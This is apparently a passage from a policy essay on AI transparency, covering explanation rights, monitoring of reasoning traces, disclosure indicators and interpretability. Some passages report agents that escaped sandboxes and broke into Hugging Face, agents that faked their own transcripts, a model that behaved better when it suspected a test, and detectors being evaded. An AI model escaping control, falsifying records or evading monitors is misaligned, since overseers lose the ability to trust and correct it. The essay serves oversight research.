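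It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The EU amended the Act in the summer of 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the amendment postpones sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems like these. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its original date of 2 August 2026 seems to stand. But the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, and a company could argue that no system is high-risk under Article 86 until those rules apply.

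None of these laws requires a reasoning trace. The organisation can write its explanation after the decision, as a justification, but American lenders and companies under the GDPR must accurately state which factors affected the decision. This is a sensible compromise for finding errors. An applicant can check a few factors against what they know about themselves, and would probably find 5,000 words of a model's working less useful. The main burden falls on organisations that can't tell which factors mattered. They have to test their system, for example by changing one detail of an application at a time, or use a system they understand.

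### Users who see only a summary

Chatbot users generally see only as much of the reasoning as the company chooses to show. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning trace and showed a summary. Davies and Bearman give two reasons why a developer might do this. First, a rival can train its own model on the traces and cheaply gain some of the original model's ability. Second, the traces may contain harmful content, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may have worked through part of the method before refusing.

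The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading AI developers, gives a third reason in its *Issue Brief* (2026). It declines to recommend publishing traces because publication would pressure developers to "sanitize" them.

This argument also serves the commercial interest that the Forum's members have in secrecy. It is still a good argument, because Baker's penalty changed the traces and publication changed the Federal Reserve's meetings.

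Users lose something when they see a summary instead of the full reasoning trace, but how much depends on who they are. The people who judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to exam questions accepted as many wrong answers with the trace as without it, so hiding it from them would have let few extra errors through. Specialists might lose more, because a summary can leave out an assumption they would have challenged. Researchers outside the company can't test the trace's faithfulness or legibility without the original text.

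Some of this loss is avoidable. In a report on misbehaving AI agents, OpenAI printed extracts from their reasoning next to what it called "plain-language interpretations". Davies and Bearman presume it added these because the originals were hard to read. Readers could at least compare the two, which they can't do when a company releases only the summary. For everyday questions, requiring chatbots to link factual claims to sources would probably help people catch more errors than a rule about reasoning traces, since people who could check an answer against the original article caught far more wrong answers than people with an AI's explanation.

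### The developer's own monitors

A company that has its own monitors read reasoning traces reveals nothing to rivals, and it can leave the traces untrained. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's trace monitor wasn't running, but according to the company's own account, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

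OpenAI can't be certain what its monitor would have done, but if OpenAI is right, the reasoning was written down and nobody read it in time. To help, a law would have had to require somebody to read the traces, as well as requiring models to write readable ones. Davies and Bearman leave coverage out of their proposals, though they note that outside testers have found weaknesses in coverage.

Traces from the incident also had to be read with care. METR found that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed a scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained passages that an agent had successfully faked. All the fakes METR found were small, but it couldn't rule out having missed better ones.

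Running monitors takes computing power and staff time. Developers could give up much more by keeping reasoning in a form worth monitoring, if models that reason without text prove cheaper or more capable. Delaney, Guest and Araujo call this a coordination problem in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). Suppose two companies sell similar models, and dropping written reasoning would cut running costs by a tenth. Either company could undercut the other by switching, but if both switch, neither gains an advantage and both lose the traces their monitors used, even though both might have preferred to keep them.

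Delaney and colleagues discuss voluntary agreements between companies, national rules and international treaties. Which of these is needed depends on what they call the monitorability tax, meaning how much developers give up to stay monitorable compared with what society gains. A voluntary agreement might hold if developers give up little, but they would have more reason to break it as they gave up more. A national law wouldn't bind competitors abroad. Since nobody knows how large the tax is, they recommend steps that would be useful in any case. They say developers should publish their monitorability results, and governments should prepare ways to verify compliance before they have a rule to enforce.

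### Outside evaluators

Davies and Bearman, in the latest version of their report (November 2026), argue that developers should regularly disclose five indicators, one for each thing that has to go right if a monitor is to catch a problem by reading a trace. They also audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October. All three companies got the same marks:

| Indicator | What the developer would disclose | Audit result |
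|---|---|---|
| Access | Raw traces and details of the model's basic design, for qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | The average legibility of traces on a 0–4 scale | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results of tests for all three kinds of unfaithful trace | Partial |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor | Partial |
| Uplift | How monitors do with actions only, the trace only, and everything | Full |

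Uplift is the most useful of these for deciding whether a requirement is worthwhile. If a monitor catches 60 of 100 harmful acts from the actions alone and 85 when it also reads the trace, without raising more false alarms, the uplift is 25 extra catches. If uplift falls to 2, Davies and Bearman think developers and regulators should reconsider how much effort to put into preserving traces.

They conclude that reporting all five is feasible, because at least one developer has already reported each of them. Their own audit supports this less than it appears to, since four of the five have not been fully disclosed by any developer. "Partial" disclosure often means that a company tested one kind of task, published the result in a research paper rather than with the model, or released a summary instead of the data. The choice of indicators also rests partly on judgement. The original authors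 scored 21 candidates themselves and asked roughly ten researchers whether the scores seemed reasonable.

Access matters most, because outsiders can't check the other four results without the traces. Davies and Bearman would limit access to groups such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the companies, which reduces the risk of copying and of harmful text reaching the public. Several developers have already given METR raw traces from internal models for a pilot study of risks, and Google DeepMind has said it may share traces for specific safety checks. Anthropic is more cautious about sharing details of its models' design. It would "generally seek" to share them if they were highly relevant to a risk assessment, but it worries about leaks.

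Disclosure lets outsiders see when models become harder to monitor, but it doesn't stop this from happening. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was much harder to monitor than its predecessor, drew much criticism, and released the model anyway. *Loss of Oversight*, an AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based partly on 25 expert interviews, also recommends that developers track and report such changes. AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, warns that some loss of oversight could otherwise go unnoticed because developers don't routinely measure many of the properties that oversight depends on.

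For the five indicators, Davies and Bearman specify what to report and mostly leave the testing method open, because companies could train their models to do well on a test that everyone had to use. But they complain that companies are hard to compare today because their methods differ, and a flexible rule would leave much of that problem in place. An outside evaluator who could run the same unpublished tests at all three companies would avoid both problems.

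### Should the law require models to reason in words?

Some proposals go beyond disclosure. Davies and Bearman describe one by Shah and Dragan, who want commitments from developers, or possibly regulation, to preserve designs whose reasoning people can read. A developer that moved away from written reasoning would have to show that its model was no harder to monitor. Another proposal, by Greenblatt and colleagues, would have developers report "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation a model can do without writing down an intermediate step that people can interpret. If one model can carry out 50 dependent steps before it has to write something and its successor can carry out 500, the successor can do much more reasoning that people can't see, even if its traces look the same.

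The Forum recommends only that developers prefer designs that need written reasoning, "all else equal". Companies can easily accept a norm with that qualification, because all else is rarely equal when a new design is cheaper. In his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak says that most policy measures in this area involve complex trade-offs.

One objection to a mandate is that models would perform worse. The evidence on how much worse is poor, because the experiments on the legibility tax used simple mathematics problems and didn't measure how much performance would be lost by giving up a new design. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a post by one of Delaney's team, explains that the team focused on designs with no written reasoning because it found these the most worrying, as a model's internal states are so far very hard to interpret. Delaney and colleagues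 think such designs might perform about as well for less money. If they do, a mandate would mostly raise prices. If they are much better, it would also deny people medical or scientific results that a monitored model couldn't produce, and give companies in countries without the rule a strong advantage.

A mandate could also give false assurance. A company could satisfy a badly written rule with a model that does most of its reasoning internally and then writes a tidy account. This is why Davies and Bearman ask for details of the design as well as the trace. A better rule would require developers to show that the trace improves detection. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of misbehaviour tested, and might be weak evidence about deliberate underperformance, where developers most need the trace.

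The remaining objection is that a rule about written reasoning ties the law to one technology. Language models may not reason in text ten years from now, and a law that required them to could block a safer method. The Forum's answer is that its preference lasts only until other methods give a similar level of insight, while Shah and Dragan would let a developer change the design if the developer could show that monitoring hadn't suffered. But somebody has to judge the evidence, and AISI's experts disagreed about how far monitoring actions alone would prevent harm.

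The case for disclosure to qualified outsiders is therefore much stronger than the case for banning a design. Disclosure is a comparatively small burden and would help to measure the drawbacks of a ban. Waiting has drawbacks too, because a company that has built its products around a model without readable reasoning is unlikely to go back voluntarily.

### Using a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks explaining complex models is the wrong approach for decisions such as bail and parole. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that no separate explanation of such a model can be completely faithful. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be an equally good model, so nobody would need the original. If it matches in only 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other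 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

Rudin denies that readable models have to be less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or income. Her example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The whole model is:

- Predict an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20.
- Otherwise, predict one if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
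- Otherwise, predict one if the defendant has more than three previous offences.
- In all other cases, predict no arrest.

The short model was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use. COMPAS draws on a long questionnaire, and its formula is secret. Anyone can see that the short model treats young men more harshly than young women and can object to that. With COMPAS, a defendant can't even easily find out whether a clerk's typing error changed the score.

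Rudin proposes that nobody should use an unreadable model for a high-stakes decision if a readable one performs as well. A weaker rule would require the seller of an unreadable model to report how accurate a readable one was on the same data. This rule would be easy to follow, and it would force companies to find out whether they needed an unreadable model. Caruana's readable pneumonia model suggests that they sometimes wouldn't need one.

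The proposal works for loans, bail and hospital admissions, where lenders, courts and doctors already record a few dozen facts about each person. It doesn't help a company that wants an AI to write software or summarise a contract, because nobody knows how to do those things with a few rules. People also still have to test the model on new cases, because being able to read it doesn't make its predictions right.

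### Testing behaviour and reading the network

Testing what a model does does not require knowing whether its reasoning is faithful. It may be the cheapest check on frequent decisions, such as whether to approve bank loans, but it is weaker when the model can tell it is being tested.

Henry describes a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers put the model in 100 situations designed to elicit misbehavior. It never misbehaved, but in more than 80 of them its output included a suspicion that it was being tested. The researchers then compared its activations, the numbers a network computes as it works, for phrases such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and pushed the activations away from patterns that seemed to represent fiction. The model's output mentioned tests less often, and with some of these patterns the model misbehaved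 in as many as 8% to 9% of cases. Pushing the activations in random directions had no such effect.

The behavioural test had therefore made the model look somewhat better than it was. Even with the interference, it did no worse than its predecessor, at about 11%, and Anthropic thinks that noticing a test mainly reminded the model of its principles. But researchers could not have found the second figure by observing the model's behaviour or counting its remarks.

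Researchers have also begun to translate activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training two copies of a model together. One copy describes a set of activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Closer reconstructions earn a higher reward. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this tool revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

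These descriptions raise the same question as a reasoning trace. The training rewards text that lets the second copy recover the numbers, but doesn't directly reward text for being true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they confirmed their main findings with other methods. A careful user of the tool would have to confirm findings this way each time.

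Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand networks completely, which has proved difficult, towards tools that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Translation into text works well enough for Anthropic to use it in working monitors, but the team doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Lindsey also says the tools have become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing down its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and others at Google DeepMind, announced a similar change of direction in December 2025.

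A model might also learn to evade these tools. Henry cites an experiment in which Bailey and colleagues reduced a detector's catch rate to zero, though they needed access to the detector or control over the model's training. A developer that trained a model to satisfy such a detector would face much the same problem as one that graded the model's traces.

Reading a network's internal activity also takes more access than reading its text. METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They had about 1,300 transcripts, but METR couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. For models whose internals outsiders can't access, Henry suggests running a smaller public model on the same inputs and reading its activity instead. However, the smaller model may represent the situation differently from the agents.
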